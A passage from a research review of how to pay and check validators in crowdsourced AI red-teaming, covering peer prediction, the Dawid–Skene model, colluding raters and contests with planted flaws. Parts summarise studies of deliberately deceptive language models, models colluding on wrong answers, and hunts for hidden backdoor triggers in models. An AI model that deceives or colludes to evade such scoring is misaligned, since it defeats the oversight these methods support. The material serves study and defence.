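These results show which strategies would pay best, but people may not find or follow them. Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction in *Trick or Treat* (2014). Participants played a repeated game in real time. Each received private information, reported on it and earned money according to how the reports compared. The researchers inferred people's strategies with a hidden Markov model, which estimates the strategy behind a series of actions and when that strategy changes.

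When pay depended on comparing players' answers, players coordinated on uninformative ones. Most told the truth when their pay did not depend on such comparisons, so the payment rule seems to have made honest people less honest. However, players were given their information without having to work for it, so the experiment tested honesty and not effort. Repeated rounds also gave them time to settle on a common answer. Validators who never learn what the others said would find this harder.

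Shaw, Horton and Chen's 2011 experiment had a more encouraging result. They hired workers on Mechanical Turk to answer questions about a website's content and randomly assigned them different social and financial incentives. Answers were more accurate when workers had a financial incentive and had to think about how others would answer, as in the Bayesian truth serum. Most of the other incentives had little effect. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the payment formula, which few workers can have worked through, and how much came from asking them to think about other people's answers.

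The two experiments differ in how easily people could coordinate. The workers in 2011 did a single task on their own, while the players in 2014 could adjust to one another over many rounds. A 2014 study by Faltings and colleagues also found little trouble with uninformative answers, but Shnayder and colleagues note that its participants had many possible answers, which made it harder to settle on the same one. Validators who can only accept or reject have an obvious answer to settle on, especially if they talk to each other on a workers' forum.

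Lehman (2024) reviewed more than 25 methods of paying people to tell the truth and found that the evidence of their effects on people is limited and generally weak. Most are too complicated to explain to participants, which also makes them hard to test. Correlated agreement is simpler than many, but a worker who sees only a total at the end of the week may not be able to tell its payments from a random bonus.

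### Agreeing on a cheap signal

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that a rater who makes no effort can only guess. In practice, such a rater can also go by things seen at a glance, such as an essay's length or an alarming word in a chatbot's reply. Gao and colleagues call this a "low-quality signal", and later work calls it a "cheap signal". If all raters base their answers on the same signal of this kind, they agree on each item and their answers differ from item to item, just as careful answers would.

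Suppose 5% of submissions are genuine, and an alarming word appears in 14% of submissions, whether genuine or not. Validators who accept exactly the submissions containing that word always agree on the same submission, and their answers on different submissions match 75.92% of the time. Their average score is 0.24, about four times the 0.06 of careful validators. At $1.15 a point, they earn 28 cents per item without reading, while careful validators earn 7 cents, which only covers their effort. The organiser can't tell the two groups apart by their acceptance rates, since both accept 14%.

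Gao and colleagues prove that no payment rule can avoid this problem entirely if it uses only the raters' reports and doesn't depend on knowing in advance how raters' signals are distributed. Nearly all practical peer prediction rules fit this description.

Their first theorem states that, for any such rule, there are situations in which honest, careful reporting is not the best equilibrium for everyone. The proof uses two kinds of information, one that takes care to gather and one that takes little effort, and people could report either honestly in equilibrium. The rule can't pay more for the careful kind in every case, because the organiser doesn't know which statistical pattern belongs to it. Whichever pattern the rule pays more for could belong to the low-effort kind.

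The second theorem also accounts for effort, and its conclusion is stronger. If the careful and easy signals have exactly the same statistical pattern, any rule must pay the same for both. Only the careful signal takes work, so every rater is better off if they all use the easy one.

Neither theorem implies that every low-effort signal is a problem. Raters may notice different things, or the most obvious feature may produce less agreement than careful reading. But an organiser can't rule the problem out from the reports alone without knowing which features raters can see.

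### Adding peer prediction to spot checks

Peer prediction might at least reduce the number of expert checks an organiser needs. Dasgupta and Ghosh dismiss random checking on its own as wasteful. They also prove that if each item has even a small chance of reaching an honest rater who does better than guessing, everyone taking care is essentially the only equilibrium. But this proof again assumes that raters have no signals they can get with little effort.

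Gao and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion when raters can rely on signals that take little effort to observe. They compare two schemes that both pay for agreement with an expert on checked items. On unchecked items, one pays a fixed amount and the other uses peer prediction. Their third theorem covers cases where, if effort were free and the organiser checked nothing, relying on the low-effort signal would be an equilibrium that pays everyone more than honest reporting. In these cases, the scheme with peer prediction needs at least as many checks as the one with fixed pay.

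Suppose half of all submissions are genuine, careful validators are right 90% of the time, and each point is worth $1. Suppose also that an alarming word appears in half the submissions, whether or not they are genuine. On each checked item, a careful validator earns an average of 40 cents, while one who judges only by the word earns an average of nothing. If validators get fixed pay for unchecked items and care costs them 7 cents per item, being careful is worthwhile once the organiser checks 17.5% of all items (0.07/0.40).

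With peer prediction on the unchecked items, validators earn 32 cents if they all take care and 50 cents if they all use the shortcut. When the organiser checks a share *p*, they are better off taking care only if

0.40*p* + 0.32(1 − *p*) − 0.07 ≥ 0.50(1 − *p*),

which requires checking about 43%. Even then, a validator who expects everyone else to use the shortcut should use it too. That remains true until the organiser checks about 63%. The checks have to make up for the effort and also for the money that peer prediction pays people to agree on the wrong thing.

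Gao and colleagues show that all of the roughly twelve practical rules they knew of meet the theorem's condition, given some assumptions about the low-effort signal and the scoring formula. They conclude that an organiser with access to an expert does better by dropping peer prediction and paying a fixed amount for unchecked items.

### The reply: how many checks is peer prediction worth?

Xu and colleagues dispute how general that conclusion is. They measure a payment rule by its spot check equivalence, the share of items an expert would have to check to motivate people equally well. A value of 0.5 means that peer prediction motivates people as well as having an expert check half the items. Those checks would cost $1,250 if there were 500 items and the expert charged $5 per item.

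The simulation had 50 workers who each judged 50 of 500 items, with five workers per item and four possible answers. The accuracy of full-effort workers came from a Mechanical Turk dataset, and pay depended on how many other workers each one outscored. Correlated agreement sustained an effort of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, as well as checking slightly less than 50% of items would. Paying for simple agreement did as well as checking more than 60%, and so did a rule that pays more for agreeing on uncommon answers.

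These values fell sharply when workers made little effort, because each worker's score then depended on other people's careless answers. Correlated agreement also did better when each worker judged more items, since it has to estimate how often different answers occur together.

Xu and colleagues trace the disagreement with the 2016 result to three of its assumptions. First, Gao and colleagues add up separate payments for each item, but paying by rank often motivates people for less money. Second, they fix the size of the payments, although an organiser could pay more per check and check less. Third, they assume that everyone who makes no effort sees exactly the same signal. Xu and colleagues argue that the theorem's condition amounts to assuming that peer prediction has a spot check equivalence of zero, so the finding that it doesn't help is unsurprising.

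The third assumption seems to matter most. Making the payments for checked items ten times larger in the example above would cut the necessary checks to 1.75% with fixed pay and about 6% with peer prediction. Peer prediction would still require more checks than fixed pay.

The simulations leave out signals that take little effort to judge. Workers who made no effort gave random answers, and all workers honestly reported what they saw. The four answers were also fairly evenly spread, with true shares between 20% and 32%, so the results are weak evidence about a test in which 95% of submissions fail. Xu and colleagues concede that low-effort signals could still be a very strong objection in practice. Their example is people who rate AI answers by how authoritative the answers sound, which is much easier to judge than whether they are true.

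### Subtracting what an AI would have said

Chatbots make it especially easy for workers to agree without doing the work, because workers who ask the same chatbot will get similar answers. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose that the organiser also ask an AI model and reward only the agreement that the model's answers don't explain.

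The organiser first sorts the items by the AI's answer. Within each group, the method works like correlated agreement, with a reward when two workers give the same answer to the same item and a deduction when their answers to two different items match. Because both items have the same AI label, workers who copied that label agree equally often in both comparisons and score zero. Careful workers can still earn a positive score by agreeing with each other about where the AI went wrong.

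The score careful workers can earn depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose half the items are violations, and both the AI and the workers are right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. Among items the AI calls violations, 90% are violations, so careful workers score 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8², or about 0.12, instead of 0.32. If the AI is right 99% of the time, they score only about 0.013. The AI's error rate replaces the base rate in the formula, so paying for care becomes expensive for much the same reason as when violations are rare.

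Workers who copy AI labels score exactly zero only if the organiser's own AI labels match the copied ones. Zhang and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, each label the same items three times. Two sets of labels from the same model usually agreed more than the third set could explain, so the strictest conditions for their method failed. But when the organiser used the same model as the copiers, two people's labels still had more in common with each other than with the AI's labels, and more than two AI copies had with each other. In one dataset, GPT-4's labels initially matched people's answers more closely than two experts' answers matched each other, but this reversed after the researchers accounted for a separate set of GPT-4 labels.

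That weaker condition is enough to deter people who copy or guess on some items and work honestly on the rest. It does not protect against someone who does the work and then blends their answer with the AI's to raise their score, though Zhang and colleagues consider this unrealistic for people who cheat to save effort.

They tested the method on existing labels by replacing some workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, guessed, or mostly gave the most common answer. The table shows how often a randomly chosen original worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater. Chance is 50%. The figures in brackets are for the worst tenth of the simulated crowds.

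| Task | Correlated agreement | With AI labels taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 84% (75%) | 85% (81%) |
| Offensive comments | 92% (88%) | 94% (91%) |
| Toxic comments | 89% (83%) | 91% (87%) |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 70% (43%) | 85% (77%) |

The improvement is small for the three kinds of comments and large for comparing AI answers. In the worst crowds for that task, ordinary correlated agreement ranked cheaters above honest workers more than half the time. The organiser usually needed AI labels for only half the items to beat ordinary correlated agreement, and sometimes for only a fifth.

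Some original workers scored lower than the average cheater. They may have cheated too, or had harder items, so an organiser who withheld pay below a fixed score would punish some honest people. The method also helps less when few people copy or when copiers use many different models, because older methods can already spot them as outliers. An organiser who doesn't know which model people use can calculate a score for each likely model and keep the lowest.

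Nobody's pay depended on these scores, so the tests show how well the method detects cheating, not whether it prevents cheating. The five models are also much weaker than those available to workers in late 2026. Zhang and colleagues warn that if AI becomes much better than people at a task, people may have only their mistakes left in common, and the method would then reward those mistakes.

### Scoring AI models against each other

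Researchers have also begun to use peer prediction on AI models themselves. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to cases where models are too capable for the available judges. Several models answer the same question. A separate and possibly much weaker model then estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without any help and then after seeing another model's answer. The second model's score is

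log P(answer | other model's answer) − log P(answer).

If seeing the other answer raises the estimated probability from 10% to 20%, the model that gave that answer scores log 2, or about 0.69. The idea is that a truthful, informative answer helps predict what others will say, and a misleading one doesn't.

The researchers used 37,079 questions from 85 fields and used the known answers only to evaluate the results. In one experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it again to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

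Peer prediction was best at telling honest from deceptive answers when the predicting model was much smaller than the models it scored. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't work out the answer alone, so a good or bad hint makes a bigger difference. A larger predictor also did worse in a test of which answers were correct. The correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with a predictor of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly reached 0.24.

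Models can also agree on wrong answers. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once half the models were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, honest answers still scored higher when half the models were deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were. The researchers' proof covers a single model that starts to deceive while the others stay honest, and they leave collusion as an open problem.

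The method works much better in mathematics and biology than in the humanities and general knowledge. Across topics within a subject, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' expectations differ more outside the sciences. Raters often disagree in the same way about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, so an organiser would need to test the method on submissions that experts have already judged before using it to set pay.

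## Estimating the truth from disagreeing raters: the Dawid–Skene model

Peer prediction scores validators without determining which submissions are genuine. An organiser with several verdicts on each submission can also use them to estimate the right answers and each validator's error rates together. The standard method comes from medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate how often each clinician records a patient's condition wrongly, even when nobody knows the true condition. Statisticians call such unknown answers latent, so this is a latent truth model.

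In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists used a standard form to rate the health of 45 patients before an operation, on a four-point scale. One of them rated every form three times, several weeks apart. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*, refitted the model to these ratings. They estimate that the anaesthetist who gave repeat ratings rated patients who truly belonged in category 1 correctly 86% of the time and gave them a 2 about 10% of the time. For 40 of the patients, the ratings left almost no doubt about the true category. One of the other five patients had a 61% chance of being a 2 and a 39% chance of being a 1. Because the true categories are unknown, the accuracy of these figures depends on the model's assumptions.

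### How the model weighs votes

For yes-or-no verdicts, the model needs the base rate and two numbers for each validator: the share of genuine submissions they accept and the share of bad ones they wrongly accept. If *r* is the base rate, the probability that a submission is genuine is

*rA* / (*rA* + (1 − *r*)*B*).

*A* is the probability that the validators would vote as they did if the submission were genuine, and *B* is the probability that they would do so if it were not. The organiser calculates each by multiplying together the corresponding probabilities for the individual validators.

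Suppose three validators correctly judge 90%, 60% and 60% of submissions, both those that show a violation and those that don't. The first says that a transcript shows a violation, and the other two say it doesn't. If it does, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. If half of all submissions show violations, the probability that this one does is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 0.80, even though the majority said no.

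At a base rate of 10%, the same votes give a probability of only about 0.31. A violation is more likely than not when the base rate exceeds 20%. The same three votes could therefore earn a bounty when the model being tested is weak but not when it is well defended. A red teamer might reasonably object that other people's submissions have nothing to do with their own transcript.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the validators' mistakes are independent once the truth is fixed. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists two further assumptions, that each validator behaves the same way throughout and that an item affects a validator's answer only through its true category. The second implies that all genuine submissions are equally easy to recognise.

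### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The organiser usually knows neither the base rate nor the validators' accuracy. The model estimates them by alternating between two calculations:

1. As a first guess, take the share of validators who accepted each submission as the probability that it is genuine.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the base rate and each validator's error rates.
3. Use those estimates in the formula above to recalculate the probability for each submission.
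4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers barely change.

In step 2, a submission with an 80% chance of being genuine counts as 0.8 of a genuine submission and 0.2 of a bad one. Suppose four submissions have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and a validator accepts all but the third. The four count as 2 genuine submissions, and the validator accepted 1.8 of these, or 90%. They also count as 2 bad submissions, and the validator accepted 1.2 of these, or 60%, which is too many.

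The procedure is called expectation–maximisation, or EM, and Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure". It needs at least three validators. Three validators can vote yes or no in eight combinations, which gives seven independent frequencies, just enough to estimate the base rate and six error rates. Two validators give only three independent frequencies, too few to estimate the base rate and four error rates.

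Organisers with only two raters therefore need outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models to classify records of how programmers used AI, and started the procedure from 400 human labels.

Even with many validators, the model would fit the votes equally well if "yes" and "no" swapped meanings and everyone who seemed to be right 90% of the time were actually right 10% of the time. Organisers rule this out by assuming that most raters do better than chance. By default, Pullin and colleagues treat each rater as if the organiser had already seen eight of that rater's ratings for each true category, 60% of them right.

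That assumption also helps when data are scarce. If 5 of 100 submissions are genuine, a validator who catches 90% of violations has a 59% chance of catching all five and looking perfect. With the default assumption, the model would estimate that someone who caught all five catches about 75% of violations. Another version of the model uses estimates for the whole crowd to improve the estimate for each rater, which generally gives better predictions.

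### Why copied answers look accurate

Shared mistakes break the independence assumption. If the two 60% validators in the example both relied on the same alarming word, their two votes should count as only one. The probability of a violation then rises from 0.80 to 0.86 at even prior odds, and from 0.31 to 0.40 at a 10% base rate.

The error can be much larger when the organiser also has to estimate the validators' accuracy. Suppose two of three validators accept every submission that contains a particular word and reject the rest, though the word appears equally often in genuine and bad submissions. The third validator reads carefully. The model can fit all these votes perfectly by treating every submission with the word as genuine and every other as bad. It would then rate the first two validators as 100% accurate and the careful one as no better than chance.

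Copiers can distort the estimates even when they are a minority. Suppose half of all submissions are genuine, half contain the word, and three careful validators are each right 90% of the time. If two others accept exactly the submissions that contain the word, treating the word as the truth fits the votes better than the real answers do, because two people who never disagree are less likely by chance than three who usually agree. EM would probably still settle near the real answers if it started from each submission's share of acceptances, because it finds a good fit near its starting point, which may not be the best fit overall. A different starting point could lead to the wrong answers.

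### Allowing for difficult items

A plain refusal is easy to judge, while a half-helpful answer is not. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added difficulty to the model. The probability that a rater is right is

1 / (1 + e^(−*αβ*)),

where *α* is the rater's skill and *β* is how easy the item is. A rater with a skill of 2 is right 88% of the time when *β* is 1 but only 62% of the time when it is 0.25. EM estimates the skills, the difficulties and the right answers together.

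A simulation compared three methods on 1,000 images, half easy and half hard, with 50 raters. All the raters were right about the easy images. On the hard ones, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%.

| Method | Images labelled wrongly |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.2% |
| Dawid–Skene | 8.4% |
| Model with difficulty | 4.5% |

Whitehill and colleagues give the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, which is probably reversed. If 48 of 50 raters were good, the majority would almost never be wrong, whereas with two good and 48 bad, it would be wrong about 10.5% of the time, close to the reported figure.

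The Dawid–Skene model did worse because it gives each rater one average accuracy across easy and hard images. Bad raters are right 77% of the time overall and good ones 97.5%, so a good rater's vote counts about three times as much as a bad rater's. On the hard images, it should count about 18 times as much.

In one test, 20 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were spontaneous or social. The model that accounts for difficulty agreed with two trained experts on 125 photographs, and majority vote agreed with them on 115. Calling every smile social would have matched the experts on 102, so both methods did better than that, but neither did very well. The test did not include the Dawid–Skene model.

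The formula can't describe items that mislead most people. In it, a skilled rater's accuracy falls towards 50% as an item gets harder, but never below 50%. If a chatbot's answer sounds harmless to everyone except a specialist, most raters will be confidently wrong, and the model will probably classify the item as an easy "no". *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds further item features, including how easy the answer is to guess. The paper argues that the original model misses patterns in real ratings and so biases the data used to train AI models.

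### Raters who work against the organiser

A rater who always gives the wrong answer is as useful as one who is always right, provided the organiser knows which is which. The model that includes difficulty gives such a rater negative skill and reverses their votes. Whitehill and colleagues added up to 750 mostly reversed labels to the 3,572 real ones from the smile test. Majority vote became much less accurate, while their model stayed accurate. Even at 750, though, the added labels were only 17% of the total.

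*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated larger attacks, with 40 ordinary workers, five experts and up to 40 saboteurs. Two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until saboteurs made up about 35% of the crowd. Their results varied more from run to run as the number of saboteurs grew, so an organiser who runs only one exercise could get an unusually poor result. A vote weighted by each worker's estimated reliability did worse than a simple majority once saboteurs reached about 30%.

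Real saboteurs may also change their behaviour, for example by working carefully at first and then guessing. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, therefore look for unusual raters without assuming how they cheat. Whenever raters disagree about an item, those who said yes share one penalty point and those who said no share another. If four raters say yes and one says no, the four get a quarter of a point each and the dissenter gets a whole point. The organiser removes the raters with the highest average penalties before estimating the answers.

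A second version gives each side's whole penalty point to one rater on that side, chosen to spread the penalties as evenly as possible. It doesn't adjust for how many items someone has rated, so people who rate many disputed items tend to collect the most points. The table shows what this version added to a yes-or-no form of the Dawid–Skene model.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Raters removed |
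|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 93.0% | 93.3% | 5 |
| Order of events | 94.1% | 94.1% | 0 |
| Relevance of documents (711 items) | 70.2% | 81.2% | 6 |
| Relevance of documents (2,269 items) | 67.0% | 68.6% | 9 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 71.2% | 71.7% | 1 |

The average gain is 2.7 percentage points, and most of it comes from one dataset. About 83% of the right answers in that dataset were "yes", so always answering "yes" would have beaten the improved method. Jagabathula and colleagues also report the result for whichever number of removals, up to ten, worked best, which an organiser couldn't identify without the right answers. Across all the estimation methods they tried, removing raters matched or improved accuracy in about 70% of cases and lowered it in the rest.

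### When colluding raters are the majority

The penalty method assumes that most raters are honest. Suppose three honest raters judge every item correctly and five colluders always give the opposite answer. Each honest rater receives a penalty of 1/3 per item, and each colluder 1/5. An organiser who removes the three raters with the highest penalties therefore removes all the honest ones. The Dawid–Skene model would fail too, since it would treat the colluders' answers as the truth and could reverse the honest raters' votes.

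No statistical method can fully solve this problem. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that a group of colluders can make itself indistinguishable from an equally large group of honest raters. In the simplest case, one honest rater and one liar disagree about everything, and nothing in their answers shows who is lying. Adding honest raters to each item reduces the damage a given number of colluders can do.

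The organiser can break the tie with trusted checks. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies a crowd that rates items made by other workers, much as validators judge red teamers' submissions. Some raters are reliable, and the rest may answer in any way, even maliciously. The organiser wants to collect almost all the good items while keeping the share of bad ones in the collection below *ε*.

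They prove that this is possible if the organiser checks a number of items roughly proportional to 1/(*βε*²), where *β* is the share of good items and *ε* is the tolerated share of bad ones. That number doesn't grow with the size of the crowd or the number of items. Halving *β* doubles the checks needed, and halving *ε* quadruples them. The share of reliable raters, *α*, affects only the number of items each rater must judge, which is roughly proportional to 1/(*βα*³*ε*⁴). Halving *α* therefore means each rater has to judge eight times as many items. These formulas show how the work grows, but not how many checks a particular exercise needs.

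### Paying by estimated accuracy

The Dawid–Skene model cleans data that people have already produced, and it isn't in itself a payment rule. It assumes that each rater has fixed error rates, but if pay depends on the model's estimates, raters have a reason to give the answer they expect it to produce.

Suppose a validator with a chemistry degree is 90% sure that a chatbot's answer is dangerous. Other validators will probably see only a vague reply, so she thinks there is a 30% chance that the Dawid–Skene model will label it a violation. If the organiser pays $1 for matching the model's label, an honest "yes" earns her 30 cents on average and a false "no" earns 70 cents. The false answer also tends to raise her estimated accuracy, so her later votes count for more.

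*Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) overlooks this difference. It proposes paying one unit for each answer that matches the crowd's combined answer, and a smaller fixed amount for choosing "unsure". It argues that honesty pays best because someone who is 90% confident expects to earn 0.9 units by answering. This argument holds only if the chance of being right equals the chance of matching the crowd. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) reports that payments based on how close one worker's answer is to another's will, at best, lead workers to report the understanding they share.

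*Theseus* (2017), which proposes a payment scheme for data that people collect with their phones, considers paying more to workers whom a latent truth model rates as more reliable. It rejects this option on the grounds that workers' responses would be too hard to analyse, and uses a form of peer prediction instead.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing*, did analyse such payments. For each answer, a worker earns

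*a*(*S* − 0.5) + *b*,

where *S* is the estimated probability that the answer is right, *b* is base pay and *a* sets the size of the bonus. A guesser is right half the time and earns only *b* on average. If careful workers are right 90% of the time and care costs 7 cents, *a* has to exceed 17.5 cents (0.07/0.40). A learning program adjusts *a* between rounds according to how workers respond.

Hu and colleagues prove that careful, honest work is then a worker's best choice, but only if everyone else is also careful and honest. The proof also requires enough raters for the number of items. If the raters are right 90% of the time, the proof covers at most 34 items with three raters and at most 357 with five.

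In simulations, payments under this rule varied less than under Dasgupta and Ghosh's peer prediction rule and hardly depended on the base rate. That sounds useful for tests in which violations are rare, but the rule doesn't subtract chance agreement, and the analysis assumes that a lazy worker is right only half the time. If 5% of submissions are genuine and the model estimates the truth correctly, someone who always says no earns an average bonus of 0.45*a*, more than the 0.40*a* earned by a careful worker who does the work and is right 90% of the time.

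Hu and colleagues tested their scheme only on simulated workers. When those workers always chose the best-paying strategy, the learning program did slightly worse than the best fixed bonus. It did considerably better when the workers learned gradually from experience.

They also found that estimated accuracy can be misleading when used to monitor a crowd. When they replaced many real labels with random ones, two standard methods, including EM, overestimated the accuracy of their own answers by up to 45 percentage points. Accuracy in this test could range only from 50% to 100%, so the estimate could be nearly perfect when the answers were hardly better than guesses. An organiser who relied on these estimates might not notice that validators had stopped reading.

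Known answers can make such payments safer. *Deep Bayesian Trust* (2018) also pays workers for estimated accuracy, but it gives only some workers questions with known answers and estimates the accuracy of the others from how their answers correlate with their peers' answers. The paper proves that workers can't gain by manipulating this system. The proof depends on a model of how workers behave, and validators who all rely on the same signal that takes little effort to check would be a hard test of it.

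### When disagreement is not error

All these methods assume that each item has one right answer, but people often disagree about what counts as harmful. The DICES dataset (2023) records every rater's verdict, along with their age, gender and ethnicity, instead of averaging the verdicts. In one part of it, 123 people in the United States each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations.

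A latent truth model would turn some differences between validators into error rates. Suppose 100 validators judge 1,000 submissions. They all see a violation in 100 submissions, and none of them sees one in another 800. The last 100 contain religious images that offend the 40 validators from one region but not the other 60. The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each submission has one true label, so it would attribute this disagreement to errors by one group or the other.

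In this case, the model treats the 40 as correct and estimates that the other 60 missed half of all violations. If the groups had 20 and 80 members, it would treat the 80 as correct and estimate that the 20 wrongly accepted 11% of harmless submissions. The result depends on which pattern is easier to explain as independent mistakes, not on whose judgement is more reasonable. If pay followed estimated accuracy, the group rated less accurate would earn less for having a different view.

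Filtering out unusual raters can have the same effect. Jagabathula and colleagues found that their method had removed four people from the tweet dataset who were accurate on only one of the two kinds of tweet. They acknowledge that such patterns may reflect differences in how people judge sentiment.

Recent AI safety data contain similar cases. In the 2026 study where one annotator marked far more prompt-reply pairs as harmful than the other, either the second annotator missed 42% of the harmful replies or the first wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless ones, depending on which annotator was right. More annotators would show which standard is more common but not which one the organiser should use. Ford and colleagues (2026) also suggest that some models' replies are inherently more ambiguous. If so, even perfectly careful raters would disagree about them.

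An organiser can fit the model separately within each group of validators and report the results side by side. This still corrects for carelessness but doesn't count a group's shared view as a mistake. It requires enough validators in each group, and the organiser has to know which differences between validators matter. For a disputed harm, the organiser could also define success as a set share of validators objecting, which makes disagreement part of what is measured.

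Asking the same validator twice also helps to separate error from opinion. In the 1979 data, one anaesthetist rated every form three times. If a validator's verdict changes after a few weeks, the likely reason is carelessness or a close call. If it stays the same, and others with a similar background share it, it is more likely to reflect a real difference in judgement. But consistency alone doesn't prove care, because someone who always says no, or always bases the verdict on the same word, will also give the same answer twice.

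## Which methods carry over to red teaming, with a worked payment scheme

The table compares the eight cases. The base rates are only a rough guide, since each organiser defined success differently.

| Case | Who finds | Who judges | Do several people judge the same item? | What the organiser logs | Base rate | Main gaming problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 exercise | Crowd workers | The same workers | Only in a sample | Every conversation | About 35%, by self-rating | Reused templates |
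| Adversarial NLI and Adversarial Nibbler | Crowd workers; volunteers | Other workers; trained raters | Yes | Attempts and verdicts | 51%; 31% | Doubtful claims; sheer volume |
| ZEW experiments | Study participants | A program | No | Every message and score | Unknown | None reported, but the program's errors were exploitable |
| Prize contests | The public | Mostly programs, with some appeals to people | Only on appeal | Attempts and submissions | 13% (Gray Swan) to 83% (HackAPrompt) | Variations on attacks that already work |
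| Software bug bounties | Anyone | The project's own team | Yes, at curl | Only what the reporter sends | About 5–15% at curl | Mass-produced and exaggerated reports |
| Peer grading with spot-checks | Students write the essays | Classmates and teaching assistants | Yes | Grades and reviews | Does not apply | Average grades given without reading |
| Peer prediction | The organiser supplies the items | Raters | Yes | Ratings | Varies | Agreement on uninformative answers |
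| Dawid–Skene model | The organiser supplies the items | Raters | Yes | Ratings | The model estimates it | Copied answers that look accurate |

Red-teaming exercises also differ in how they divide the work. In their review, Feffer and colleagues found some with a single prompting role and others with separate roles for prompting, judging and reporting.

### Why finding differs from rating

Gold questions, peer prediction and the Dawid–Skene model all rely on people answering fixed questions, usually the same ones that others answer. Validators do this when they decide whether a transcript meets the success criterion, so the methods apply directly to them. Gold questions and random expert checks seem the safest basis for validators' pay. Peer prediction pays very little extra for careful work when violations are rare, and it can reward validators for all taking the same shortcut.

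Red teamers choose what to test and write their own attacks, so if one reports a flaw and another doesn't, the second may have been looking elsewhere. Paying them for agreement would also reward the wrong findings, because obscure flaws are a better reason to hire a crowd than obvious ones. If 60% of red teamers find an obvious flaw and 2% find an obscure one, a $50 reward for matching a randomly chosen colleague pays an average of $30 for the obvious flaw and $1 for the obscure one.

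An organiser can still use these methods on red teamers indirectly. Each submission becomes a fixed question that several validators can judge, and other people can try to replicate the attack on the same model. But validation and replication only test what red teamers submit. They can't show whether someone who submitted nothing searched carefully or did no work. To learn that, the organiser must already know of a flaw in the model.

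### Tests with planted flaws

Several organisations have asked people or AI systems to find planted flaws, and some paid for success. None of the tests described here compared payment rules.

The largest prizes went to software in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition's design, describes it as the largest so far for fully autonomous systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. In the final, seven teams' systems competed for prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million by searching open-source projects for vulnerabilities, according to Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway!* (2025). The organisers inserted flaws into existing code, including curl's, according to Stenberg's *AIxCC curl details* (2025).

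The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA. CyberScoop gives these results as 77% and 61%, so there were about 70 planted flaws. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and DARPA awarded points for those too. A contest that pays only for planted flaws gives people a reason to ignore all others.

The scoring guide from AIxCC (2025) includes an accuracy multiplier, and teams could lose points by wrongly pairing a repair with a flaw. The winner had the highest rate of accurate submissions, and the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), reports accuracy above 90%. The penalties may have encouraged this accuracy, but the competition had no comparison group.

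Other contests have paid people to find flaws planted in AI models. In 2023, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* offered $1,000 for each of four trojans, which are planted behaviours that a particular input triggers. Everyone who identified a trojan shared the money for it. Two entries found all four, two found three and one found one, so the contest paid $4,000 for 15 correct answers, or about $267 each.

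*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* (2026) offered a bounty that doubled daily until 20 July for finding a single hidden trigger. The organiser committed to the answer in advance, so it couldn't change it to avoid paying. But the doubling encouraged people to withhold findings. Anyone who found the trigger early would earn more on average by waiting another day, unless there was at least an even chance that someone else would claim the bounty first.

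A contest that the trading firm Jane Street launched in February 2026 shows how easily sincere people can be wrong about hidden flaws. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up. Three solved one of the main models, and nobody solved the other two. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, claimed to have solved all three, and another participant replied that he had "completely solved the challenge". When Jane Street published the answers, he acknowledged that he was wrong about every model. He had observed real changes in behaviour, but they were not the planted ones. (The entrants' accounts don't give the size of the prizes.)

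Planted flaws don't remove borderline cases either. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the warm-up trigger often worked on a wider range of inputs than Jane Street had intended. Someone who reported one of those inputs would have found something real, but not the official answer.

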